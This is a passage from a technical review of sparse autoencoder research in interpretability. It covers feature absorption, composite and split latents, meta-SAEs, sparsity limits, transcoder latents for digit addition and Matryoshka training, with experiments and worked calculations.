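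They initially suspected that co-occurrence and the sparsity penalty caused absorption but had not proved it. In October 2024, they tested the idea on synthetic data in *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*. A later version of the paper includes the basic experiment and a proof that absorption lowers the loss in this setup.

The data had four orthogonal features in a 50-dimensional space, and the SAE had four latents. One feature, "blue", occurred on 25 per cent of inputs, and the other three, including "navy", each occurred on 5 per cent. When all four were independent, the SAE recovered them perfectly. In a second version of the data, navy occurred only on blue inputs, still on 5 per cent of all inputs. The "blue" latent then stopped firing on navy inputs, and the "navy" latent's decoder direction became a mixture of blue and navy. The "navy" latent fired at 1.42 when both features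 were present, close to the $\sqrt2$ needed for a composite of two features.

Absorption reduces L1 as much as the composite latent for a blue square does, but it takes fewer latents. Exclusive coding of "blue" and "square" needs three latents, while two are enough for "blue" and "navy" because navy never occurs without blue. This explains why absorption appeared in a dictionary with exactly as many latents as features, while the composite for independent features appeared in a dictionary with more latents than features.

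Absorption also affects interactions differently. Calculating an interaction between navy and blue requires the response to an input that is navy but not blue, and no such input exists. The product of the two features is just "navy", so any response to them has order one both before and after absorption. Absorption changes the weight of the "navy" latent, which now includes the effect of blue.

However, absorption can increase the number of interactions with other features. If the network responds to large blue things, the atomic dictionary needs only the pair "blue" and "large". After absorption, the dictionary also needs the pair "navy" and "large", because the "blue" latent no longer fires on navy things.

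Two variations showed that absorption can be partial. In the first, the size of blue varied slightly from input to input. A "navy" latent with a fixed mixture can't match these changes, so the "blue" latent fired weakly to make up the difference. Its value was 0.20 when blue had size 1.0 and 0.10 when blue had size 0.9, and it was off when blue had size 0.75.

In the second variation, navy occurred without blue 5 per cent of the time. With a low penalty, the "blue" latent still fired on inputs with both features, at 0.61 instead of 1. When the group raised the penalty fourfold, the "blue" latent stopped firing on those inputs, and the "navy" latent fired at 0.70 when navy occurred alone. If the "navy" latent mixes both features equally, the reconstruction then contains half of the navy and an equal amount of blue, which is absent from the input. Training leaves this error in place because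 it is rare.

Tied weights again solved the problem. They also worked for ten features in nine dimensions, where the features must overlap, although the reconstruction was no longer perfect.

### Dictionaries with too few latents

The success of tied weights depended on having enough latents. *Broken Latents* trained SAEs with five latents on data with 20 features, which differed in size and frequency. When the features were independent, both tied and untied SAEs learned the five that contributed most to the squared error and ignored the rest.

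The tied SAE failed when the data had a hierarchy. The researchers numbered the features from 0 to 19 and made feature 12, which the SAE had not represented before, occur whenever feature 5 or feature 7 did. The latent for feature 5 then included some of feature 12 and a negative amount of feature 7, and the latent for feature 7 included some of feature 12 and a negative amount of feature 5. The negative amounts probably compensate for inputs with both features 5 and 7, where the two latents would otherwise add too much of feature 12. When the researchers instead made feature 6, the largest contributor, occur with 5 and 7, the SAE used only two latents for mixtures of these three features and used the freed latent for feature 3.

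The data had one general feature, two specific features that occurred only with it, and one independent feature. Even with a single latent, both kinds of SAE learned a mixture of the general feature and the two specific ones. The researchers concluded that one shouldn't rely on a small dictionary to separate general features from specific ones. Matryoshka SAEs, which train small dictionaries inside larger ones, are based on the assumption that small dictionaries do this.

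They also thought that SAEs for language models almost certainly have fewer latents than the models have features. If so, the experiments with too few latents are the more relevant ones. That would fit their experience with Google's language model Gemma 2 2B, where tied SAEs still seemed to show absorption or something similar.

### A limit on L0 that is too low

These experiments from 2024 used L1 penalties, which were a natural explanation for the mixed latents. The two-latent proof in *Sparse but Wrong* showed that a limit on L0 can also cause them. In that paper's experiments, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso mainly used BatchTopK, which keeps the largest activation values across a batch of inputs. Its average L0 doesn't have to be a whole number.

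Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's smallest experiment has five features, each present on 40 per cent of the inputs, so an average input contains two. The fifth feature is positively correlated with the other four, which are uncorrelated with each other. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features correctly. With an L0 of 1.8, the latents for the other four features each took on some of the fifth. They had started this SAE from the correct dictionary, so training moved it away from the correct solution. When the correlations were negative, the latents took on a negative amount of the fifth feature.

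The latents for the four uncorrelated features didn't mix with each other, although two of these features occur together by chance on 16 per cent of the inputs. Co-occurrence alone therefore had no visible effect here. In the earlier calculation, any co-occurrence was enough to tilt an atomic latent, but that calculation allowed only one active latent, which is a much stricter limit than an average of 1.8 latents for two features.

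A larger experiment used 50 features with random correlations, of which 11 were active on average. The SAE learned the correct dictionary when trained with an L0 of 11. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features, and with an L0 of 18, some were mixtures but many were still correct. The SAE trained with an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary under the same limit, so a researcher who chose between them by reconstruction at equal sparsity would reject the correct one.

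The starting L0 also affected which features the SAE learned. An SAE that began with an L0 of 20 and came down to 11 during training learned the correct features, but one that began at 2 and went up to 11 kept many wrong ones.

In real models nobody knows the right L0, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of mixing that doesn't require knowing the features. If latents are mixtures, their decoder directions overlap with many inputs on which the latents should be inactive. In the synthetic data, this overlap was smallest at an L0 of 11. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, a similar measure suggested an L0 of about 200, while many published SAEs have an L0 below 100. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard the measure as a guide rather than a precise test, because it doesn't always rise when L0 is too high.

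These mixtures are distorted atomic latents, not separate latents for a combination such as "blue square". So the main change since 2024 is in the diagnosis. An L1 penalty can produce exclusive composites, but avoiding L1 isn't enough to get atomic latents.

### Testing combinations directly

In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested whether a combined input activates the same latents as its parts. For two features, they recorded which latents fired on each feature alone and which fired on both together. If the latents are atomic, the combined input should activate every latent from the two separate inputs and no others. With an exclusive composite, it would activate one new latent and none of the expected ones.

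The first experiments used 10, 50 or 100 independent features in a 50-dimensional space and standard SAEs with 8 to 100 latents. The latents expected for combined inputs mostly matched those that activated, with overlap scores between about 0.8 and 1. The largest deviation occurred with ten features and few latents, where combined inputs lost some expected latents but rarely activated new ones, which doesn't look like the effect of composite latents. In 1,000-dimensional spaces, agreement was poor when the SAE had far too few latents and improved sharply once their number approached the number of features.

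The scores are averages over many pairs, so they can be high even when a dictionary contains a composite like the one in *Broken Latents*. Ten features form 45 pairs, so a dictionary with one exclusive composite and otherwise perfect latents would still have an average score of about 0.98. The results are good evidence that composites aren't widespread in a dictionary when features are independent, but they can't rule out a few.

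Language models behaved differently. Bolik and colleagues compared the latents active on the noun in prompts such as "This is a shovel" with those in versions that added one or more adjectives, such as "yellow". Adding adjectives typically turned off 20 to 60 per cent of the latents that were active without them. Absorption could explain some of this loss, but Bolik and colleagues think it doesn't explain all of it, because the losses were similar in Matryoshka SAEs, which are supposed to reduce absorption.

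The comparison with the synthetic data is inexact because, in that data, the activation vector for two features is the sum of the separate vectors. In a language model, an earlier adjective can change the noun's whole activation vector, so a latent may disappear because the network no longer represents its feature at that point. Bolik and colleagues found some support for this in middle layers, where about 60 per cent of the lost latents had been active at an earlier layer.

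Bolik and colleagues also checked how far the lost latents were from firing. About 80 per cent of those that had been active earlier had encoder values close to zero on the noun. They took this as a sign that nothing was suppressing these latents. But it doesn't rule out exclusive coding, because the encoder $\mathrm{relu}(b - s)$ gives exactly zero for a blue square with equal amounts of both features.

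### Latents whose size matters

All these tests treat a latent mainly as on or off. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* (2026) describes a case where this isn't enough. A small transformer learned to copy two symbols in the right order. It represents the order through the relative sizes of the symbols' features and has no separate feature for it.

In an SAE trained on this network, the value of one latent had a correlation of 0.807 with how much more attention the network gave to the first symbol than to the second. For 98 per cent of the latents, the correlation was below 0.004 in absolute value. Scaling this one latent swapped the symbols in 49.8 per cent of all outputs, and in 77.8 per cent of those where it was active. The latent was therefore far from sparse, being active for roughly 64 per cent of the outputs.

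Such latents complicate the definition of interaction order. The formula for two binary features relies on $b^2 = b$, which fails for a latent whose magnitude carries information. A single latent can then have an effect that isn't proportional to its value, and a count based only on which latents are active together would miss this effect.

The table lists the experiments that had a known set of features to recover.

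| Experiment | Setup | Co-occurrence | Dictionary size | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anders and colleagues | 4 features in 2 dimensions, equal sizes | Always one from each set | 4 | Mostly composites, which describe this data better |
| Same | Independent sizes | Always one from each set | 4 | Composites in almost every setting |
| Same | 75 per cent single features | Pairs on 25 per cent of inputs | 4 | Original features more often, but not reliably |
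| *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* | 4 features in 50 dimensions | Independent | 4 | All features recovered |
| Same | Same | One feature implies another | 4 | Absorption if untied; all features recovered if tied |
| *Broken Latents* | 4 features in 20 dimensions | Independent | 8 | One composite if untied; none if tied |
| Same | 20 features in 50 dimensions | Independent | 5 | The five largest contributors recovered |
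| Same | Same | Two features each imply a third | 5 | Mixed latents even if tied |
| *Sparse but Wrong* | 5 features in 20 dimensions | One correlated with the other four | 5 | Correct at an L0 of 2; mixed at 1.8 |
| Same | 50 features in 100 dimensions | Random correlations | 50 | Correct at an L0 of 11; all mixed at 5; some mixed at 18 |
| Bolik and colleagues | 10 to 100 features in 50 dimensions | Independent | 8 to 100 | Combined inputs mostly activate the expected latents |

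## Evidence from dictionaries trained on language models

Bricken and colleagues trained a dictionary of 512 latents on one layer of a small language model and found a latent for the word "the" in mathematical prose. A dictionary of 16,384 latents for the same layer had several narrower latents instead, including ones for "the" in texts about machine learning, in abstract algebra and topology, and in gravitation and field theory. Feature splitting is when several narrower latents in a larger dictionary replace one latent in a smaller one.

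The specific latents also affect the model's next word differently. The general latent makes words such as "denominator", "remainder" and "theorem" more likely. The machine learning latent makes "dataset" and "classifier" more likely, and the algebra latent does the same for "quotient" and "subgroup".

A second example involves base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. The smallest dictionary had one latent for it, and a dictionary with 4,096 latents had three. One of the three responded mainly to letters and another mainly to digits. Bricken and colleagues decoded the strings that most activated the third and found ordinary text. The digit latent could easily combine two atomic features, "base64" and "digit". It is harder to see which simpler latents would combine into "base64 that encodes text".

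### Two readings of feature splitting

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that the specific latents are closer to the network's real units. If so, the network has many similar units for "the", and a small dictionary covers them with one latent because it lacks room for more. A small dictionary would then be a useful summary of a larger one.

Till's argument about sparsity suggests the opposite, that the real units are atomic features such as "the" and "topology" and the larger dictionary uses its extra latents for combinations of them. If so, a larger dictionary can describe the network less accurately. For instance, a researcher who monitors a general latent for deception would miss every case in which a latent for "deception in exams" fires instead.

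Split latents usually have similar decoder directions, which is what both readings predict. If the network has separate units for "the" in topology and "the" in analysis, both have to make nouns more likely, so it makes sense for their directions to be close. If the latents are composites, they are similar because they share a part. Suppose that "the", "topology" and "analysis" have perpendicular directions of length one. The equal-parts composites for "the" in topology and "the" in analysis then have a cosine similarity of

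$$\frac{(v_{\text{the}} + v_{\text{top}})}{\sqrt2} \cdot \frac{(v_{\text{the}} + v_{\text{an}})}{\sqrt2} = \frac12 .$$

If "the" contributes twice as much as the subject, the similarity rises to 0.8. A high cosine similarity therefore can't decide between the readings.

The different next-word predictions don't settle the question either. In this one-layer model, the activations that the dictionary describes affect next-word scores linearly, apart from a normalisation step. If "the" adds 2 to the score of every noun and "topology" adds 2 to that of every topological term, then "quotient" gains 4 without any interaction between the two. A composite latent for "the" in topology would favour exactly the words that Bricken and colleagues observed.

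They also noticed that the latents don't form a simple tree. Some latents in a larger dictionary closely resemble several latents in the smaller one, as if those had merged. We would expect this of a "blue square" latent if the smaller dictionary had "blue" and "square". Leask and colleagues set out to study this pattern.

### Stitching dictionaries of different sizes

Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries by moving latents from a larger one into a smaller one, a method they call SAE stitching. They used eight SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two for layer 12 of Google's Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. The Gemma dictionaries come from Gemma Scope, an openly available collection.

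For each latent in the larger dictionary, they found the most similar decoder direction in the smaller one. They classed the latent as novel if the cosine similarity was below a threshold, and as a reconstruction latent otherwise. They chose thresholds of 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma because adding latents below these values to the smaller dictionary tended to improve its reconstruction. Adding latents above them tended to make it worse, since the smaller dictionary already had something similar and the reconstruction then included it twice.

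Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest GPT-2 dictionary, 657 were novel, meaning that they had no close counterpart among the 768 latents of the smallest. One of them is active on the phrase "make sure". Adding the novel latents to the smallest dictionary reduced its squared error by almost 10 per cent. Two dictionaries of the same size had counterparts for 94 per cent of each other's latents, so differences between training runs can't account for so many novel latents. Larger dictionaries evidently capture features that smaller ones don't.

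The reconstruction latents are the ones that could be composites. Leask and colleagues linked every pair of latents across the two dictionaries whose similarity was above the threshold, then exchanged whole groups of linked latents. Swapping in the larger dictionary's counterparts lowered L0 on average. The effect on reconstruction is less clear, because they report in the main text that the swaps improved it on average, but in the appendix that individual swaps generally increased the error. Both could be true if a few swaps brought large improvements. The appendix plot leaves out outliers, which could include such swaps.

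The lower L0 shows that the larger dictionary describes some of the same information with fewer active latents, as it would with composites. It would also do so if the network had a real unit for "the" in topology, because a small dictionary without that unit would have to approximate it with "the" and "topology" together. The savings are also hard to see in the dictionaries as a whole, because novel latents add to L0 while swaps reduce it:

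| Dictionary size | Average L0 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

Some reconstruction latents had links to several latents in the smaller dictionary, which Leask and colleagues took as a sign of composition. A short calculation suggests that, with the thresholds used, counting these links is a poor way to count composites. If the component features are perpendicular, a "blue square" latent made of equal parts has a similarity of 0.707 with both "blue" and "square", so it barely passes the GPT-2 threshold. With two parts blue to one part square, the similarities are 0.89 and 0.45, and the latent looks like an ordinary split of "blue". A composite of three equal parts has a similarity of only 0.58 with each, so it counts as novel.

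At a threshold of 0.7, a latent with two links is more likely to lie between two latents that were already similar than to combine two unrelated ones. Missing links might help explain why swaps often increase the error. If "blue square" replaces "blue" while "square" stays in the dictionary, the reconstruction of a blue square contains the square twice. The lower threshold for Gemma would detect more composites, since even a composite of six equal parts has a similarity of 0.41 with each part.

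Leask and colleagues also tested how dictionary size affects two practical tasks. They first tried to predict a property of a text, such as its sentiment or language, from a single latent. As dictionary size increased, accuracy rose on some datasets and fell on others. They then removed the latents most relevant to one class of texts and checked whether this harmed the detection of that class alone. Larger dictionaries generally did worse, though not with every increase in size. This would make sense if splitting had spread each class over more latents, but the result does not show which latents are the real units.

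### Dictionaries of decoder directions

A meta-SAE avoids the threshold. It is an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE, and it approximates each one as a sum of a few shared parts, called meta-latents. If "blue square" points along the sum of "blue" and "square", a meta-SAE can recover both parts even if the original dictionary has no latent for either.

Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE on the decoder directions of the GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents and used an average of four for each direction. In the best-known example, it decomposed a latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, Germany, space and astronomy, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. A latent for rugby decomposed into meta-latents for sports, sports leagues, Ireland, and words starting with R, and a latent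 for the Android operating system into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems, and Californian cities.

These parts are easy to recognise, but they aren't all components of a concept the way "blue" is a component of "blue square". Californian cities, for example, are associated with Android, perhaps because of the technology companies there. The initial letters also show that a direction can carry information about spelling as well as meaning.

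The meta-SAE explained 55.47 per cent of the variance of the decoder directions. For random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the best four of 2,304 random candidates would explain less than a tenth of the variance, so the decoder directions share parts. But almost half of their variance remains unexplained, and it could include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists.

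To test whether the parts were informative, Leask and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o-mini describe the latents and the meta-latents. They then showed it the descriptions of one latent's parts and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly for 73 per cent of a sample of 1,000 latents, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. But the four wrong answers were random latents, so "famous", "German" and "scientist" would usually be enough to pick out Einstein. Choosing between Einstein and Max Planck would have been a stricter test of whether the parts account for the whole latent.

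Many meta-latents pointed in nearly the same direction as a latent in a smaller, ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with that of the most similar ordinary latent and retrained the encoder, reconstruction was only slightly worse. This is better evidence for composites than the links between dictionaries, because it means that directions learned from GPT-2's activations can also serve as building blocks for the larger dictionary's latents.

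The meta-latents may themselves be composite. A meta-SAE also has to use few active latents, which favors a single latent for "German scientist" just as it favors one for "blue square" in an ordinary SAE. The result also leaves open which reading of feature splitting is right. Even if the network had a real unit for Einstein, that unit would probably resemble the units for other scientists and famous people, because they should affect the next word in similar ways. A meta-SAE could then describe it with shared parts.

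### Latents that fire in clusters

If large dictionaries contain composites for combinations that small dictionaries describe with several latents, latents in small dictionaries should fire together more often than those in large ones. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom looked for groups of latents that fire together in dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 49,152 latents, and in Gemma Scope. For each pair of latents, they divided the number of tokens on which both were active by the number on which at least one was. They then linked only the pairs with the highest ratios and treated each connected group of latents as a cluster.

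Most latents were in no cluster, but a small fraction fired together more often than chance would predict. As the dictionaries grew, the clusters became smaller and a smaller share of latents belonged to one. Pairs also fired together less often, but much of that decline is unavoidable, because 40 active latents per token make 780 active pairs whatever the size of the dictionary. The average pair is therefore active on about one token in 380 with 768 latents, and on about one in 1.5 million with 49,152. Comparing pairs with chance is more informative, and Clarke and colleagues also found that fewer pairs exceeded chance in larger dictionaries.

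One cluster in GPT-2 Small has a latent for each day of the week and an eighth latent that fires together with them. The eighth separates tokens that begin with a space, such as " Friday", from those that don't. When a token has no leading space, the latent for the day and the eighth latent are about equally active. On its own, the eighth latent seems to be another latent for Tuesday, so a researcher who labelled latents individually would miss its role. Any effect specific to "Friday" without a leading space has order two in this dictionary, but would have order one in a dictionary with a latent for that exact token.

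The relative strength of the latents also matters in a cluster from Gemma 2 2B. One latent responds to "some of" and another to "all of", and both are active on "most of". The text tends to be "many of" when the "some of" latent is stronger and "almost all of" when the "all of" latent is stronger. Clarke and colleagues found a similar cluster, with more distinct cases, in a dictionary for the same layer with an average L0 of 22 instead of about 80. They suggest that this dictionary relies less on mixtures. A tighter limit on active latents should have this effect, although a single cluster is weak evidence.

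Clarke and colleagues explain the trend with dictionary size in a way similar to the blue square example. A small dictionary may have room only for "red" and "circle", which then fire together, while a larger one can have a latent for "red circle". They add that a cluster may therefore give no information about how the model itself combines features. Some clusters have a different cause. Several latents for the word "how" are active together when it isn't yet clear whether "how" begins a question or expresses a degree, as in "how difficult".

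### Latents for pairs of digits

Addition is a useful test case because the correct answer depends on both numbers at once. Let $a_i$ be 1 if the first number ends in the digit $i$, and let $b_j$ be 1 if the second ends in $j$. Whether the sum ends in 5 is then

$$z_5 = a_0b_5 + a_1b_4 + a_2b_3 + a_3b_2 + a_4b_1 + a_5b_0 + a_6b_9 + a_7b_8 + a_8b_7 + a_9b_6 .$$

If all digits are equally common, neither number's last digit helps on its own, because whatever the first digit is, exactly one of the ten possible second digits gives a 5. A first-order description in terms of single digits would explain none of the variation, so the effect is entirely an interaction.

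*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from Anthropic, completes the prompt "calc: 36+59=". One latent is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it makes an answer ending in 5 more likely. Other latents estimate the size of the sum, for example that it is near 92. Together they lead to the answer 95. A single latent thus replaces the product $a_6b_9$ in the formula, and its effect is first-order.

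This latent comes from a transcoder, which Ameisen and colleagues used instead of an SAE. A transcoder reads the vector that enters an MLP (the part of a layer whose neurons process each token position separately) and predicts the vector that comes out, whereas an SAE reconstructs the vector it reads. Their transcoder is cross-layer, so a latent that reads from one layer can also contribute to the predicted outputs of later layers. While an SAE latent describes something present in the activations, a transcoder latent describes when a step of the computation occurs and what that step contributes.

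Ameisen and colleagues use these latents to draw a graph of how the model reaches its answer to a particular prompt. The connections are linear. Each latent adds up its inputs and is active if the total exceeds its threshold. All interactions between latents therefore take place inside other latents, not in the connections. Someone who counted only the connections would find no interaction between 6 and 9, because that interaction takes place inside the latent that receives input from both.

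There is also a reason why a latent for "the sum is 5" can't do the whole job in one step. Suppose it should be active for 1+4 and 2+3. Before the threshold, its value is a constant plus one contribution from each number. If we write this value as $h$,

$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4) .$$

If both values on the left are positive, at least one on the right must be too, so the latent would also be active for 1+3 or 2+4. A latent for one pair doesn't have this problem, since $\mathrm{relu}(a_6 + b_9 - 1)$ is active only for 6 and 9. The original model's neurons are subject to the same constraint, so the model also needs some intermediate step, but the constraint doesn't require that step to use pairs of digits.

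A sparsity penalty also shapes the transcoder, so a composite latent could appear in it without an interaction in the model. The penalty can't fully explain the composite latents for final digits, because the model gives the right answers and those depend on the pair of digits. The latents might still divide the computation differently from the way the model does. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million latents, of which about 235 were active on an average token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent.

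Ameisen and colleagues therefore checked their account by changing activations in the model itself. When they reversed the sign of the latents for a number ending in 6, the latent for 6 and 9 weakened, as did the latents for sums ending in 5. The estimate of the sum's size stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98. They warn against reading much into the exact numbers. The final 8 could suggest that the model added 9 to itself, but suppressing the latents for 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected if the model had added 6 to itself. Reversing the latents for 6 and 9 together spread the model's answers over about five numbers.

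The same latent also works outside written sums. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found it active in a table of astronomical observations where the model had to predict a finishing time. The observation began at minute 6, earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, and the model predicted minute 45. The latent was also active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. Replacing this latent with the one for 9 and 9 changed the model's prediction from 1995 to 1998.

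This is strong evidence that the latent's direction carries the final digit of a sum and that later parts of the model use it. It is also some evidence that the latent isn't just a memorised phrase, because the three settings have little in common except the addition. It is weaker evidence that the model's own unit is a pair of digits, because replacing a direction that meant only "the result ends in 5" with one for "the result ends in 8" could produce the same change.

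Other researchers describe addition in terms of circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark, whose concurrent work Ameisen and colleagues discuss, found that language models represent a number partly by its position on circles with periods such as 2, 5, 10 and 100. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* gives a similar account of Llama 3.1 8B. When asked which month comes six months after August, the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts the result to February, using circles to represent the numbers.

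The circles don't remove the interaction. On a circle with period 10, the digits $i$ and $j$ have the angles $\alpha = 36^\circ \times i$ and $\beta = 36^\circ \times j$, and their sum has the angle $\alpha + \beta$. Its coordinates are

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta, \qquad \sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta .$$

Each term is a product of one coordinate from each number, so the order is still two, but four products replace the hundred possible pairs of final digits. The operands interact in both accounts, but the number of interactions to list differs. Ameisen and colleagues see the accounts as complementary and say that their latents may not be the most efficient way to divide the computation. Some of their important latents, such as one for numbers that start with 95, have no natural description in terms of circles.

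### What a decomposition leaves open

The network may still use Einstein as a unit even if the Einstein latent's decoder direction can be decomposed into "famous", "German" and "scientist". Suppose that the network represents a blue square as $v_b + v_s + u$, where $u$ is an extra direction for the combination. If all three are perpendicular and have length one, a meta-SAE that finds only "blue" and "square" still explains two thirds of the squared length, but misses the third that is specific to blue squares. If $u$ is half as long as the others, the two parts explain 89 per cent, but later layers may still respond strongly to $u$.

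Even a perfect decomposition would leave the question open, because a later neuron could still detect the pair from $v_b + v_s$ alone.

Two interventions on a blue square can distinguish these cases. One removes only what the parts don't explain, and the other removes only the blue part. The table shows how far the response should fall, given the earlier invented effects of 1 for blue, 2 for square and 3 for the pair.

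| How the network treats a blue square | Response | Fall after removing the remainder | Fall after removing blue only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the effects of blue and square | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Detects the pair in a later layer | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Stores the pair along its own direction | 6 | 3 | 1 |

The last column is meaningful only when compared with the effect of removing blue from an input that isn't square, which is 1 in every row. For the Einstein latent, one would first replace its contribution with the sum of its meta-latents and check whether GPT-2 still completes sentences about Einstein correctly. One would then remove "German" and compare the effect with that of removing it from a text about another German.

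Leask and colleagues judged their meta-latents by reconstruction and by descriptions, and neither test measures how GPT-2 responds to a change in the parts. The experiments on addition come closer to measuring this, since they change both the digits and the pair in the model itself. But they reverse activations instead of removing them. Reversal doubles an effect that is proportional to the activation and can have a different effect on a neuron with a threshold, so these results can't go directly into the table. The experiments also hold the model's attention patterns fixed, which leaves out any interaction that works by changing those patterns.

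Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) removed latents in many combinations, which is the right design for measuring an interaction. However, they removed whole latents, so they would not have detected an interaction between features in the same composite latent. Removing parts of a latent in different combinations would test the composite directly, as long as the altered activation vectors stay close to ones the model produces by itself.

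## Training methods that try to keep features separate

If the training loss causes composite latents, a different loss should produce fewer of them from the same activations. Several researchers have changed the loss, mostly to get latents that are easier to interpret, and their results can help test this. Nobody can count composites directly in a language model, because that would require a list of its atomic features, so the researchers used indirect measures, some of which are also affected by other changes.

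### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents in a fixed order and made the first few thousand reconstruct the activation vector by themselves. The first $m$ latents have to do this for every size $m$ in a chosen set $\mathcal{M}$, and the loss adds up their errors:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \Big\lVert x - b^{\text{dec}} - \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i \Big\rVert_2^2 .$$

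(They also add the usual term for reviving dead latents.) An ordinary SAE has only the error for the full dictionary.

This discourages exclusive coding. Suppose "blue" and "square" are in a small dictionary, "blue square" is only in the full one, and both dictionaries have an L1 penalty with weight 0.1. On a blue square, exclusive coding lowers the full dictionary's loss by 0.056, as it would in an ordinary SAE. But it leaves the small dictionary with no active latent, which raises that dictionary's loss from about 0.2 to 2. The combined loss is therefore lower when the atomic latents keep firing.

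This protection requires a smaller dictionary that contains the parts without the composite. If all three latents first appear at the same dictionary size, exclusive coding has the same advantage as before. The main experiment used dictionaries of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents, so more than half of the latents belonged only to the full dictionary.

Bussmann and colleagues trained these SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and, for comparison, trained ordinary BatchTopK SAEs with the same data order and settings. They measured absorption with the first-letter test of Chanin and colleagues. At an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for the ordinary one. The Matryoshka SAE needed an average of one latent per initial letter, while the ordinary one needed three. The Matryoshka SAE explained 70 per cent of the variance, compared with 72 per cent for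 the ordinary one, and took about 50 per cent longer to train.

Absorption increased again when Bussmann and colleagues weakened the change, either by giving the smaller dictionaries less weight in the loss or by using three dictionary sizes instead of five. This is strong evidence that the ordinary loss causes absorption.

Their evidence on composites is weaker. Their toy data contained only parent and child features, such as "blue" and "navy", and no independent colours and shapes. For Gemma, they averaged each latent's highest cosine similarity with any other latent. The average was considerably lower for Matryoshka SAEs, which they interpreted as less composition. *Tree SAE* (2026) uses the same measure. But a "navy" latent that has absorbed "blue" has a similarity of 0.71 with "blue", the same as an equal-parts "blue square" latent. Less absorption would therefore lower the average even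 if the number of composites stayed the same.

Bussmann and colleagues also trained meta-SAEs on the decoder directions. At the largest dictionary size they tested this way, 36,864 latents, a meta-SAE explained 55 per cent of the variance in the ordinary SAE's directions and 42 per cent in the Matryoshka SAE's. Each meta-SAE had a quarter as many latents as the dictionary it described, so it could have explained about 25 per cent just by copying a quarter of the directions. The 13-point difference is large compared with the amounts explained beyond that, about 30 points for the ordinary SAE and 17 for the Matryoshka SAE, but it too could come from less absorption.

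### What a narrow dictionary learns

*Broken Latents* found that a single latent can mix a general feature with its specific ones. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) later studied this problem, which they call hedging, in more detail in *Feature Hedging* and made it the main objection to Matryoshka SAEs. If a dictionary has no room for a feature, a latent for a correlated feature can reduce the reconstruction error by including some of the missing feature.

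Least squares gives the size of the effect in a simple case. Suppose that a single latent fires with value 1 whenever feature 1 is present and never otherwise. The best vector for it to add to the reconstruction is

$$v_1 + \big[P(2 \mid 1) - P(2 \mid \text{not } 1)\big]\, v_2 ,$$

where $P(2 \mid 1)$ is the frequency of feature 2 on inputs with feature 1. The decoder's constant offset accounts for the rest of feature 2. The formula agrees well with what Chanin and colleagues found when they trained SAEs with one latent on two features:

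| Relation of the features | $P(2 \mid 1)$ | $P(2 \mid \text{not } 1)$ | Predicted amount of feature 2 | Result of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | None |
| Feature 2 implies feature 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | About a quarter as much as feature 1 |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Some with a low L1 penalty, none with a high one |
| Negatively correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | A negative amount |

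For the coloured shapes, the formula predicts that a lone "blue" latent would contain no "square", because colour and shape are independent. It would contain minus one half of "red" and minus one half of "green", because each is absent from blue inputs and present in half of the others. Hedging can therefore distort "blue", but it doesn't produce a "blue square" latent from independent features.

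Chanin and colleagues measured hedging in language models by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE, continuing training, and checking how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones. In one case, the continued training removed some of the direction of a new latent for style sheets in web pages from an old latent for the HTML attribute "rel", which is used to link style sheets and other files. Hedging was much worse in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, but some still occurred in one with 65,536. The smallest dictionary inside Bussmann and colleagues' Matryoshka SAE has 2,048 latents, which puts it well within the range where hedging was much worse.

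Absorption subtracts specific features from a general latent's encoder, while hedging adds them, so Chanin and colleagues balanced the two by giving the smaller dictionaries less weight. On toy data with one parent feature and three child features, a weight of 0.25 for the small dictionary gave almost perfect latents.

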